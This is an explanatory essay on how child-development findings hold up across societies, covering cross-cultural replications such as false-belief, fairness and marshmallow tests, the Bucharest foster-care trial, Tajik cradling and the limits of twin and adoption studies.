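A simple model of a child's score helps to explain how a test can fail to measure the same thing in each group:

*score = a + b × ability + chance error*

Here *a* is the average score of children with no ability at all, and *b* is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. If *a* and *b* are the same in two groups, a gap between their average scores reflects a gap in ability. Suppose instead that printing a puzzle on paper lowers the scores of children who have rarely handled books by 15 points, however able they are. Their *a* is then 15 points lower, so they will score 15 points below an equally able group that is used to books. Researchers can still compare older and younger children within the group, because the format lowers all their scores equally. But if the instructions are so confusing that every child guesses, *b* is zero, and ten-year-olds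 will score no better than four-year-olds.

If a test has many questions, researchers can check for equivalence statistically by seeing whether the same questions are hard for both groups. Many studies of children rely on a single task with one or two questions, which leaves almost nothing to compare. In those cases, the best evidence may be what the children do when nobody is testing them.

### How a repeat can mislead

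*Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* (Wen, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which children bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to get an out-of-reach reward. About half of Western children solve it by the age of seven or eight. Among Congolese children aged 4 to 12, only 2% of the BaYaka, who are foragers, and 14% of the Bandongo, who fish and farm, did so. Outside the test, though, these children turned pipe cleaners into jewellery, decorations and toys, so the task was a poor measure of their inventiveness. In rural Zambia, children recognized fewer patterns than Western norms would predict when shown flat images, but did better when researchers used beans and stones.

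Children may also understand a task and have a reason not to do it. To find out whether toddlers recognize themselves in a mirror, an adult secretly puts a mark on the child's face and waits to see if the child wipes it off. Most children in one Kenyan study froze. After talking to local adults, the researchers realized the children knew the experimenter had put the mark there on purpose, and didn't want to disobey an authority figure.

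Many children are not used to answering a stranger's questions, and hiring a local tester solves only part of the problem. A team in Vanuatu did this and still needed a week to get an accurate translation of questions like "What time do you go to sleep most nights?" Children's behaviour in a game can also give the wrong impression of how they behave in general. During a pilot study in a Fijian village, children kept many sweets for themselves in a sharing game. As soon as the game was over, they handed the sweets out to other children, relatives and neighbouring households.

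Daniel Hruschka and colleagues (2018) described their difficulties with a test of social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people who are less close to you. As Wen and colleagues recount, the test didn't work in rural Bangladesh because people there thought about closeness differently and needed concrete choices instead of hypothetical ones. A better test doesn't always remove the difference between societies. *Generalizability is not optional* reports results from an adapted version, with real stakes, for adults in rural Bangladesh, rural Indonesia and an American university. The Americans gave up much more for people close to them than for people less close, while the Bangladeshis and Indonesians did not. All three groups were more generous to people in greater need.

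Even when everyone understands the test, a comparison between two societies may be confounded, because the societies differ in many ways at once. Researchers can partly address this by comparing children within each society. If schooling explains the difference between the societies, for example, children with more schooling should differ in the same direction from less-schooled children in their village.

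*Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* describes sensible precautions for experiments with the Tsimané of Bolivia. Tsimané assistants gave the instructions in their own language. Before the trials that counted, participants watched demonstrations, practised, and had to show through their actions that they understood the task. These precautions should prevent most misunderstandings, but they wouldn't help if a child understood the task and thought that giving the right answer would be disobedient.

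### Knowing that someone else is mistaken

In the usual test of false belief, a child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Someone moves the object, and the child has to predict where the character will look for it. Children who understand that people act on their beliefs, even wrong ones, choose the original place.

Jeremy Avis and Paul Harris (1991) adapted this test for the Baka, a people of the rainforest in south-east Cameroon. A man preparing food left, and while he was away the child moved the food from its container to a hiding place. The child then predicted where the man would look for it, and whether he would be happy or sad before and after lifting the lid. Most of the older children, who were around five, got all three predictions right, and so did some of the younger ones. A confused child would be unlikely to get all three right, so although only a few dozen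 children took part, the study is good evidence that children can acquire the ability without a Western upbringing.

In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies of children's understanding of false belief, most of them from rich countries. Young three-year-olds usually gave the wrong answer, and children reached about 50% correct at roughly three years and eight months. Some changes to the task made it easier, but older children still did better than younger ones, so the improvement with age probably reflects more than a growing ability to cope with awkward questions. The same improvement appeared in every country with enough data, though at somewhat different ages. A meta-analysis by David Liu and colleagues (2008) compared Chinese and North American children and found that the timing differed by up to two years between communities.

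The evidence from Samoa is harder to interpret. Tara Callaghan and colleagues (2005) gave a false-belief task to 267 children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and reported that most five-year-olds passed in all five countries. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble (2013) then tested more than 300 Samoan children aged 3 to 14. Most did not pass until about eight, and roughly a third of the 10- to 13-year-olds still failed. Mayer and Träuble's Samoan sample was much larger than the earlier study's samples, which averaged 53 children per country.

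One explanation is that people in Samoa and some other Pacific societies avoid speculating about what is in someone else's mind. This custom might delay the ability itself, because children hear less talk about thoughts and get less practice at guessing them. Or it might affect only the test, because a child who is reluctant to guess what someone thinks may just say where the object is. It is hard to believe that a third of Samoan twelve-year-olds couldn't work out where a brother would look for something they had moved, so at least some of the delay probably comes from the test, but nobody knows how much.

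A test that doesn't require children to answer questions might settle this. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2013) recorded where very young children in Ecuador, China and Fiji looked during short scenes, and concluded that the children already expected people to act on false beliefs. However, European and American laboratories have had trouble repeating several experiments of this type with children in their own countries, so we can't yet use the looking results to determine when Samoan children acquire this ability.

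### Reasoning about animals

In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), the psychologist Susan Carey described experiments in which American children learned that a person or an animal had an unfamiliar organ, and then decided what else had one. Four-year-olds who learned about a person often decided that other animals had the organ too. Those who learned about a dog were much less willing to generalize to other animals, and least willing to generalize to people. By the age of ten, children generalized from dogs almost as readily as from people. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and only later come to see people as one kind of animal.

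Douglas Medin and Scott Atran (2004) reviewed studies of children who had more contact with nature than Carey's did. Even young children of the Menominee, a Native American people in rural Wisconsin, did not reason mainly from humans. They sometimes used ecological relations instead, for example reasoning that a bear might share a property with bees because bears eat honey. Human-centred reasoning is therefore not a stage that every child passes through. The comparison doesn't show whether Menominee culture or experience with animals was responsible, but a 1990 study in Japan by Kayoko Inagaki suggests that experience matters. Five-year-olds who kept goldfish at home used what they knew about goldfish to make sensible guesses about frogs.

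Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Medin (2010) later tested American city children aged three and five. The five-year-olds favoured humans, as in Carey's work, but the three-year-olds did not. City children apparently pick up the human-centred pattern between those ages, perhaps from books and films in which animals talk and wear clothes. Carey had described her four-year-olds correctly, but they were too old to show where children start. Researchers could have learned this by testing younger city children, without studying other societies.

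These studies avoid some of the usual measurement problems because they compare answers about people and dogs within each group. If children in one place say yes more often to please the experimenter, this raises the number of yes answers about both and can't create an apparent preference for humans. It could hide one, though, so the three-year-olds' results call for more caution.

### Refusing an unfair share

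When children complain of unfairness, they usually mean unfairness to themselves. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested whether children also object to unfairness in their own favour. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other, with small food treats set out for each. One child, the actor, could accept the division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Some divisions were equal, with one treat for each child. In half of the pairs, the unequal divisions gave the actor one treat and the partner four, and in the other half they gave the actor four and the partner one. If actors reject unequal divisions more often than equal ones, they are giving up food to avoid inequality.

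The team tested 866 pairs of children from Boston, a small Canadian town, the Senegalese capital Dakar, and villages in India, Mexico, Peru and Uganda. In each pair, one child, aged 4 to 15, decided whether to accept or refuse divisions between the two. In all seven places, children learned to refuse divisions that gave them less than their partner. American and Canadian children did so by age 4 to 6, whereas Maya children in Mexico did so only by about 10. Refusing to get more than the partner appeared only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and only in later childhood.

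If a behaviour is found in all seven societies studied, the formula for runs without exceptions gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 35% on the share of societies that lack it. Even that bound assumes a random sample, and Blake and colleagues point out that none of their societies lived by foraging, herding or small-scale gardening.

The negative results are weaker evidence. Only 437 actors faced divisions in their own favour, or about 62 per society, spread over many ages, so the study could easily have missed a modest tendency to refuse. Children in the other four societies may also start refusing as teenagers or adults. And a child who accepts four treats may intend to share them later, as the children in the Fijian village did, but the choice would still be scored as accepting an advantage.

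The meaning of the common behaviour is also uncertain. Children who refuse one treat when their partner would get four may be applying a rule of fairness, or they may not want a rival to get ahead. They lose one treat by refusing and their partner loses four, so refusing isn't generous. Blake and colleagues suggest that the Maya children may start refusing at a later age because they live in a close-knit village with less competition between children.

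The Ugandan result did not fit Blake and colleagues' prediction that children from WEIRD societies would be more likely to refuse an advantage. The schools where the team recruited had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have promoted Western norms. The team proposes testing this in Ugandan communities with similar customs but different schools. If this explanation is right, whether children learn to refuse an advantage depends partly on the norms around them, but the study did not measure those norms.

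### Waiting for a second treat

In the marshmallow test, an adult puts a treat in front of a child and leaves, promising a second one if the child hasn't eaten the first when the adult returns. The test is famous because American children who waited longer tended to do better later in life, though researchers disagree about how strong the link is. Many people therefore see it as a measure of self-control.

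The psychologist Bettina Lamm and colleagues gave the marshmallow test to 125 middle-class German four-year-olds and 76 Nso four-year-olds from farming families in Cameroon (*Waiting for the Second Treat*, 2017). The Nso children's treat was a puff-puff, a small local doughnut. According to Science News' *African farmers' kids conquer the marshmallow test*, 53 of the 76 Nso children waited the full ten minutes. WGBH's *Want to teach your kids self control?* (2017) reports that only about 30% of the German children did, and that the German children whined, cried and squirmed more. The gap of 40 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

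*Waiting for the Second Treat* (2017) relates the difference to upbringing. Nso mothers emphasized respect for hierarchy and guided their children's behaviour closely, whereas German mothers encouraged independence and followed the child's lead. These goals and habits were related to how long children waited, but as in the comparison of mothers in Berlin and Delhi, they may not be the cause.

The result also doesn't show that children outside rich countries are generally more patient. In Washington State University's *African farmers' kids conquer the marshmallow test*, the anthropologist Barry Hewlett cautions that Nso parenting is typical of small-scale farmers, especially in Africa, but not of hunter-gatherers, who traditionally value individual freedom and treat people as more or less equal.

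Another comparison casts doubt on what the test measures. Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, randomly gave four- and five-year-olds either a marshmallow or a small wrapped gift and promised them a second one if they waited up to 15 minutes. The sample was 80 children from around Kyoto and Osaka and 58 from around Boulder, Colorado.

| Median waiting time, in minutes | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
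|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| United States | 3.7 | 14.5 |

Yanaoka and colleagues found that Japanese children waited longer than American children for marshmallows but less long for gifts. A study using only one of these rewards would have concluded that one group had more self-control, and the choice of reward would have determined which group. The researchers had predicted this reversal from everyday customs. Japanese children usually wait to eat until everyone has food and has said a set phrase together. American children often wait to open presents, such as until the end of a birthday party, while Japanese children tend to open them straight away.

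The reversal is much harder to explain by a general difference between the groups than a gap on a single task would be. If Japanese children were simply more obedient, or more comfortable in a laboratory, they should have waited longer for both rewards. Japanese children whose parents reported stronger habits of waiting to eat also waited longer for marshmallows (a correlation of 0.57), but not reliably longer for gifts. The American result is less secure because it was only just statistically significant, with groups of 26 and 32 children, and the team did not measure habits of waiting to open gifts.

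The Nso and German children took only a food test, so Lamm's result may reflect customs around eating as well as more general differences in upbringing. Repeating the comparison with wrapped gifts would help separate these two influences.

### Recordings of everyday talk

Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues (2023) compared children using recordings of their daily lives instead of tests. In *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, they pooled more than 40,000 hours of audio from small recorders that children wore for a day at a time. The children were between two months and four years old and lived in 12 countries, some in cities and others in farming or foraging communities. Software estimated how often adults near the child spoke and how often the child made speech-like sounds, from babbling to full sentences.

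Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech. For every additional 100 adult vocalizations they heard an hour, they made about 27 more of their own, and that increase grew by about 16 with each year of age. The mother's education, the child's sex, and growing up with more than one language made no significant difference.

The result for education seems to conflict with American research on the "word gap", in which children in poorer homes heard less language. But Bergelson and colleagues also found no effect of education among the 206 North American children in their data, so the conflict doesn't show that an American finding fails abroad. The way they measured speech may explain the difference. One meta-analysis they cite found that family status had a correlation of 0.34 with the amount of speech addressed to the child, but only 0.09 with the total amount of speech around the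 child. Bergelson and colleagues measured the total, because software can't yet reliably separate speech to a child from speech the child overhears. Their measure would also miss differences in vocabulary or sentence complexity.

As with the word gap, genes that children share with their parents could explain the link between adult talk and child speech. Talkative children may also prompt adults to talk more. Bergelson and colleagues have some evidence against this, since older children talked much more than younger ones but didn't hear more adult talk. They don't claim to have ruled out either explanation, and they recommend randomized trials.

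The study is also less informative about differences between societies than its range of countries suggests. Some researchers who contributed recordings worried that comparisons could harm minority communities, and the team analysed the 18 collections together. The study therefore found an average link across these collections, but did not establish that the link is equally strong in each society, which a same-effect claim would require.

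### The ManyBabies studies

The first ManyBabies project tested whether infants prefer the higher, slower speech that many adults use with them to speech between adults. Infants sat in front of a checkerboard on a screen while they heard recordings of American mothers speaking to their babies or to adults. Looking at the screen for longer counted as more interest in the recording. Across 67 laboratories and 2,329 infants, nearly every group preferred the speech addressed to babies. The preference was stronger among older infants and those who heard North American English at home. However, 60 of the laboratories were in Europe or North America, and none were in Africa or South America.

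Tsui, Carstensen and colleagues published results from Africa in July 2026, in *Exploring Variation in Infants’ Preference for Infant-directed Speech*. Laboratories in eight countries collected data, but two failed to record looking times because of a software bug and an experimenter's mistake, which left 200 infants, most of them between 3 and 15 months old, in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. These infants looked about 6% longer during speech addressed to babies (95% interval 2% to 10%). They heard the same American recordings as infants in the first project, so the preference did not depend on hearing a familiar language.

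The team also compared the African infants with infants in Europe, Turkey and New Zealand who had taken the same version of the test and did not hear North American English at home. The estimated difference in preference was zero, but its 95% interval ran from about −6 to +6 percentage points. The preference was only about 6%, so the data are compatible with African infants having hardly any preference or one twice as strong as the others'. Tsui and colleagues found no reliable increase with age, but say they may have had too few infants to detect one.

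This is strong evidence that the preference exists well beyond the places where researchers usually study it, but much weaker evidence about what causes it. The team did not know how much speech of this kind the infants heard at home, and because the laboratories were in cities and towns, the team may have reached few families from communities where adults seldom talk to babies. The test is also too noisy to distinguish individual infants with a strong preference from those with a weak one.

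Another ManyBabies project repeated a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Most infants in the original experiment then reached for the helper. Across 37 laboratories, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) found that just under half of the infants chose the helper, about the proportion expected by chance. Culture is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, since the original finding came from the United States and American laboratories took part in the repeat. Researchers should therefore check that a finding still replicates in its original country before attributing a failure abroad to culture.

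### Sorting the results

The table sorts the findings by how well they held up in societies other than those where researchers first established them.

| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Held | Infants prefer speech addressed to babies |
| Held | Children who hear more adult talk produce more speech (on average across societies) |
| Held, with different timing | Children come to understand false beliefs |
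| Held, with different timing | Children refuse to get less than a peer |
| Held, at a different rate | Some four-year-olds can wait for a second treat |
| Failed | Young children reason about animals mainly from humans |
| Failed | Children refuse to get more than a peer by the end of childhood |

The table leaves out the puppet experiment and the link with mothers' education because researchers failed to replicate either result in North America. The two results are therefore not evidence of how well findings hold in other societies.

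Several of these findings would change category if the claim were more specific or more general. The claim that children come to understand false beliefs held, but the claim that they do so by the age of five failed in Mayer and Träuble's Samoan sample. The fairness study appears in two rows because the team measured two behaviours. A single claim that children everywhere develop a sense of fairness might have counted as a success, which would have changed the tally from two failures out of seven to one out of six.

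Neither fraction is an estimate of how often findings about children fail abroad, because these cases are not a random draw from all such findings. They are well known partly because their results were interesting. Suppose that one finding in ten fails in other societies, and that a failure is five times as likely as a success to become well known. Failures would then make up 36% of the well-known cases:

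*(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.36*

Selection can also work in the other direction. Taking an experiment to six African countries is expensive, so researchers have good reason to choose one that has already succeeded in dozens of laboratories. Such findings are probably more reliable than average, and researchers may never test the doubtful ones abroad. Which bias is larger is hard to tell, because studies that found no difference between societies may also be harder to publish, or may have titles that people looking for cross-cultural replications would overlook.

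To estimate how often findings about children fail to hold in other societies, researchers would have to list the field's published findings, draw some at random, and repeat each study in societies chosen without regard to the expected result. They would also have to agree beforehand what counts as a failure, including how much later children in another society can reach a milestone before the original claim is considered wrong.

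## What deprivation, restraint and twin studies show about the conditions children need

To test whether children need something, such as affection, to develop normally, researchers have to study children who lacked it. Most of the evidence comes from orphanages, and some comes from places where parents restrict babies' movement. Twin and adoption studies seem to conflict with this evidence. They find that the home explains little of the difference between children, and some people conclude that upbringing hardly matters.

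### Experience the brain relies on

In 1987 the neuroscientist William Greenough and his colleagues James Black and Christopher Wallace proposed that experience shapes the brain in two ways. Normal brain development has come to rely on some experiences, such as seeing patterns of light, because nearly every member of a species has long had them at about the same age. They called this development experience-expectant. The young brain produces more connections between nerve cells than it will keep, and activity determines which survive. Experience-dependent development is ordinary learning, in which the brain changes in response to whatever an individual encounters, such as the words of Tajik or the way home from school.

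Vision is the standard example of experience-expectant development. *Use it and/or lose it* explains that signals from the two eyes compete for space in the visual cortex. If one eye receives no stimulation early in life, connections from the other eye take over a disproportionate share of that space, and this is hard to reverse. A child who misses an experience-dependent kind of learning, such as learning to swim, can usually make up for it later.

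It is harder to tell which parts of upbringing are necessary in the way that light is for vision. *Cognitive Functioning of Children in Out-of-Home Care* defines experience-expectant development as stages that happen only if the child has an experience typical of the species at a particular time. Under this definition, calling affection an "expected" experience asserts that children need it but provides no evidence that they do. Even the brain evidence can be indirect. Bell and Fox found that electrical activity in different brain regions was more closely coordinated in infants who had been crawling for one to four weeks than in infants who had not started or had crawled for longer. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, they concluded that the brain had overproduced connections in anticipation of crawling. But scalp recordings can't measure the number of connections,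 and the first weeks of practice might produce the same pattern.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

At the end of the 1990s, Romanian institutions housed tens of thousands of abandoned children. Earlier studies had found that children who left institutions for families did better, but families may have chosen the healthier children. Random assignment removes this problem, and Romania's secretary of state for child protection invited American researchers to use it there. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the children assigned to stay in institutions received the care they would have had without the study.

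Nelson et al. (2007) screened 187 children under 31 months old in six institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes. They randomly assigned the other 136 by drawing numbered slips from a hat, sending 68 to foster care and leaving 68 in institutions. The team recruited 56 foster families and paid the foster parents a salary. Social workers visited every week at first and encouraged the foster parents to form a loving, committed relationship with the child. The foster children were about 21 months old, on average, when they moved. A third group of children, who had never lived in an institution, lived with their own parents in the same city.

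In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022), Humphreys, King and colleagues retested 95 of the 136 children at age 18. The table gives average scores at three ages, on tests where 100 is roughly the average for children in general.

| Age at test | Assigned to institution | Assigned to foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77 | 86 | 103 |
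| 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

The tests differed between ages, so comparisons across a row are more reliable than those down a column. The advantage of foster care was 8 or 9 points each time, which is unusual because gains from early childhood programmes often fade.

The researchers compared the children by original assignment, even if they had since moved. This preserves the benefit of randomization but probably makes the effect look smaller than it was. By 54 months, 20 of the 68 children assigned to institutions were still in one, 31 had joined families, and 17 had left the study. By the age of 18, all but 13 of the original group had moved to families. The trial therefore compares an early move to a specially supported family with a mixture of later moves and longer stays in institutions.

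Foster care also affected how the children managed in daily life. According to *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence*, 56% of the foster group were functioning adaptively at 12, compared with 23% of the group assigned to institutions. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that at about 18 the foster group had the practical and social skills of typical 15-year-olds, and the other group had those of typical 12-year-olds.

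*Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026), the latest follow-up, reports less favorable results. At an average age of 22.6, the foster group had a higher average body mass index and larger waists, although the team had expected it to have healthier hearts and metabolisms. The team compared more than a dozen measures, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance, but earlier studies of these children had also found that those in foster care gained weight faster. Rapid catch-up growth after deprivation may itself harm health.

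### Whether there is a deadline

If children need responsive care the way the visual cortex needs light, there may be an age after which a family helps much less. The early Bucharest results seemed to fit this idea.

| Age at move to foster care | Children tested at 42 months | Average score at 42 months | Average score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 14 | 94 | 85 |
| 18 to 24 months | 16 | 89 | 87 |
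| 24 to 30 months | 22 | 80 | 78 |
| Over 30 months | 9 | 80 | 72 |

With groups this small, a gradual decline could easily look like a sharp cutoff at two years. The differences at 54 months were not statistically significant. Nelson and his co-authors preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier was better, and estimated that each extra month in an institution lowered scores at 42 months by about 0.85 points.

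Children who moved earlier had also spent longer in foster care when they were tested. To separate the effects of age and time in care, the researchers compared children who had moved before and after 18 months, using test dates when both groups had spent 16 to 18 months with their families. The earlier group scored 90 and the later group 83, a difference that could be due to chance. At age 18, Humphreys and colleagues still found slightly lower scores among children who had moved later, but the evidence was borderline. When the researchers pooled all their main outcomes, the benefit of an earlier move had faded by adolescence. Every child in the foster group moved before the age of three, so the trial can't show what happens to children who wait until six.

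A British study covers a slightly wider range of deprivation, from 1 to 43 months. It has followed 165 children adopted by British families from Romanian orphanages, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that those who had spent less than six months in an orphanage fared about as well as other British adoptees. Those who had spent longer often had lasting problems with attention and relationships, but by early adulthood they were no more likely than others to have a low IQ. The children were not randomly assigned, and their adoptive homes were more stable than many Bucharest placements, over half of which had broken down by late adolescence. Still, their recovery suggests that early deprivation doesn't always lower a child's IQ permanently.

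### Which part of family care was missing

The Bucharest trial establishes that moving children from these institutions to well-supported foster families improved their intelligence and daily functioning. It doesn't show that children can't become intelligent without a family. Children assigned to institutions scored lower but didn't lack intelligence altogether, so a claim that family care is necessary must specify the level of intelligence it is necessary for. The trial supports the claim that children, or at least an average child in Bucharest, need family care to reach the score they would otherwise have reached.

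Foster care also seems not to have brought a full recovery, since the foster group scored 21 points below children who had never lived in an institution. Some of that gap may predate their time in institutions, because the abandoned babies weighed nearly 600 grams less at birth and the researchers know little about their mothers' pregnancies.

A bigger limitation is that foster care changed many conditions together. *Electroencephalogram activity related to psychopathological and neuropsychological symptoms in institutionalised minors* lists adequate food and health care, enough stimulation, and stable relationships with adults as three things that institutions often fail to provide. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. The trial had two groups, so it could compare only two of these and can't show how much each condition contributed. The foster children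 may also have had more freedom to move and, later, better schools.

Humphreys and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the treatment's effect on IQ at 18 passed through particular intermediate changes. Ratings of the caregivers' behaviour in early childhood accounted for 49% of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment to the caregiver accounted for 71%. These shares add up to 120%, so they must overlap. The children's height, weight and head size did not account for a significant part of the effect, which is some evidence against food as the main explanation.

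However, the researchers randomized only the placement, not the caregivers' behaviour within it. A child who is quick to smile and talk may get more attention and also score well later, which would make attention look more influential than it is. The caregiving measure was also a single overall rating, which could reflect conversation, comfort or play. Humphreys and colleagues consider the relationship a likely mechanism but say they can't exclude nutrition, schools or neighbourhoods.

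A project in St Petersburg in the 2000s came close to changing only one part of institutional life. The team trained staff in one orphanage to respond more warmly to the children. In a second, it also gave each child fewer and more constant caregivers, and it left a third as it was. Children in the second orphanage improved most, even though the project had not changed their food or medical care. The team did not assign the orphanages at random, and three are too few to rule out other differences between them, but the result supports the view that relationships are one of the things children in institutions lack.

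Neither project compared a Western style of parenting with the care that children receive in a place such as a Tsimané village. Tsimané infants hear little speech addressed to them, but they live among relatives who know them. An institution where staff work in shifts and all the children eat, sleep and use the toilet on schedule is a poor model of that village. The Bucharest results are therefore good evidence against such institutions, but they are not evidence that children need to be raised the way Boston parents raise them.

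### Infants bound in cradles

Some Romanian orphans spent most of the day in their cribs, so lack of movement might explain part of their delay. The orphans also lacked attention, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Studying infants in Tajikistan could separate them, according to a research grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, because parents there severely restrict infants' movement but give them plenty of affection.

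Tajik parents lay infants on their backs in a wooden cradle called a gahvora and bind their bodies and limbs. A built-in drain keeps the infants dry, so parents can leave them there for hours. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2018) filmed 146 mothers using the cradle with infants aged 1 to 24 months for *The ties that bind*. The infants could barely move. Mothers bound them in very similar ways but differed a good deal in how long they left them there.

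Many Tajik infants are restrained for most of the day and still learn to walk, so walking does not depend on being free to move for most of the day. In 2023, Karasik, Karen Adolph and colleagues reported that these infants reached milestones such as sitting and walking late by World Health Organization standards, but that four- and five-year-olds who had been restrained as infants had motor skills in line with the standards. Studies of milder restraints elsewhere have had mixed results. Navajo infants on cradleboards, who were asleep for most of the time they were bound, showed no detectable delay, but Chinese infants kept in bags of sand for more than 16 hours a day sat and walked late.

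In a newer experiment, *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) tested learning in 26 three-month-olds. At that age, Tajik infants spend 18 to 22 hours a day in the cradle. The researchers tied a ribbon to one of the infant's ankles and, after a few minutes, connected it to a hanging mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. The infants came to kick more with that leg than with the other, and they kept kicking after the researchers disconnected the ribbon. Many then became upset, which suggests they had expected the mobile to move. Infants who had just left the cradle kicked less at first but caught up by the end of the session.

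This is good evidence that months of restraint don't prevent infants from learning what their actions do. The experiment can't show that restraint has no ill effects, because it had no comparison group of infants who were free to move. Nearly all Tajik families use the cradle, so such a group would be hard to find locally. Five other infants were too fussy to finish, and they may have found the task hardest.

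*Cultural Cascades and Infant Resilience* presents the gahvora as a challenge to theories that infants need continuous, unrestricted movement. It is a counterexample to that claim, but three-month-olds who spend 18 to 22 hours a day in the cradle still have two to six hours outside it. That may be enough, so the Tajik evidence doesn't rule out the weaker claim that infants need some free movement. It also makes restraint a slightly less likely explanation for the orphans' delays, but only slightly, because kicking a mobile at three months is very different from taking an IQ test at 18. The Association for Psychological Science's *Culture is Bound to Shape Motor Development* suggests that the cradle may help babies sleep better, keep them calmer and make them better at managing their emotions as they grow up, but researchers have not yet tested this.

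### What a small shared-environment effect means

Some people draw nearly the opposite lesson from twin studies, including some who write about how AI systems acquire values. Behaviour geneticists, who study how genes and environments contribute to differences between people, divide the variance of a trait (a measure of how much people differ in it) into three parts:

*total variance = genetic variance + shared-environment variance + the rest*

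The shared environment is whatever makes children raised in the same home alike, apart from their genes. The variation that neither genes nor the shared environment explains includes the effects of experiences that affect siblings differently, chance events in development, and measurement error. Parents may therefore influence their children without adding to the shared part, for example if a divorce makes one child anxious and the other independent.

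Twins make it possible to estimate the three parts. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences that exist between people. If both kinds of twin have equally similar environments, then:

*identical-twin correlation = (genetic variance + shared variance) / total variance*

*fraternal-twin correlation = (half the genetic variance + shared variance) / total variance*

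The identical-twin correlation minus the fraternal-twin correlation is half the fraction of the variance associated with genetic differences. Doubling this difference gives the whole fraction, called the heritability. The shared environment's fraction is the identical-twin correlation minus the heritability.

Suppose two hypothetical populations have the same genes. In population A, the homes are much alike. In population B, some children have books, enough food and years of school, while others have none of these.

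| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic variance | 50 | 50 |
| Shared-environment variance | 5 | 100 |
| The rest | 45 | 45 |
| Total variance | 100 | 195 |
| Identical-twin correlation | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Fraternal-twin correlation | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Heritability | 50% | 26% |
| Share explained by shared environment | 5% | 51% |

Heritability falls from 50% to 26% without any change in genes. A given improvement in the home could still help children equally in both populations. In that case, homes in population B would only have to be about 4.5 times as spread out in quality as those in population A, because variance grows with the square of the spread. A researcher who studied only population A might wrongly conclude that homes have little effect on children, because the homes there differ so little. Statisticians call this range restriction.

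A condition that every child grows up with adds nothing to the variance in children's scores, even if all of them would die without it. Rare deprivation adds very little. A deprivation that affects a share *p* of children and lowers their scores by *d* points adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. Suppose that growing up in an institution lowers IQ by 20 points and happens to one child in a thousand. It would add about 0.4 to a total variance of 225, or less than 0.2%. A twin study of the whole country would barely detect this effect, even though the harm to the affected children is enormous.

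A small share of the variance can also correspond to a worthwhile effect within the ordinary range of homes. If the shared environment explains 5% of the variance in IQ, children from homes one standard deviation better than average will score about 3 points higher on average, apart from any genetic advantage. Moving from a home one standard deviation below average to one that is one standard deviation above would then add nearly 7 points.

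The estimates also depend on several assumptions listed in *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, including that genes and environments don't interact much. If bedtime reading helped only children with certain genes, and families differed in how much they read, the usual method would count that joint effect as genetic. An opposite error occurs if people tend to marry partners who are genetically similar to themselves. Fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variants, and the method counts some of their genetic similarity as an effect of the home.

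### Whose twins and whose homes

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications on twins. *Missing compared to what?* reports that, averaged over nearly 18,000 traits, heritability was 49% and the shared environment explained 17%. For cognitive traits, simple formulas like those above gave a shared-environment estimate of 10%, while fitting a statistical model gave 18%, so even this well-studied estimate depends on the method.

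About a third of the publications used American twins, while Asia accounted for 5%, South America for 0.5% and Africa for 0.2%. Newer collections are a little broader. *Heritability of Psychological Traits and Developmental Milestones in Infancy* covers 79,044 pairs in 21 countries, and 16% of the pairs came from Africa, Asia or South America. Twin research therefore has much the same skew as the rest of developmental psychology. The skew matters more here than in most studies because a twin study's estimate of heritability depends directly on how much the homes in the sample differ.

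Adoption studies may underestimate how much the home matters, because agencies screen adoptive parents and turn away those who are very poor or in trouble with the law. For many traits, researchers find that unrelated children who grow up in one home are roughly no more alike than strangers, so the home seems to have little effect. In *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability* (1999), Mike Stoolmiller estimated that the variance of family environments in two adoption studies was about 67% lower than in the general population. Sampling only the top half of a normal distribution would reduce the variance by nearly as much.

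Suppose the shared environment contributes 30 of 100 units of variance in the general population. If that contribution is two thirds smaller among adoptive homes, it makes up 10 of 80 units, and its share falls from 30% to 12.5%. After correcting for this reduced variance, Stoolmiller concluded that the shared environment could account for as much as half of the variance in IQ.

Stoolmiller was trying to explain why adopted children resemble their adoptive siblings only weakly, even though adoption often raises their average scores. In 2015, for instance, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers, one raised by his biological parents and the other in an adoptive home, and found that the adopted brothers scored about 4 IQ points higher. Both results make sense if nearly all adoptive homes are good, because children then benefit from adoption but differ little according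 to which home they go to. The Bucharest trial also compared averages, so it could detect an effect that a study of differences among foster homes might have missed.

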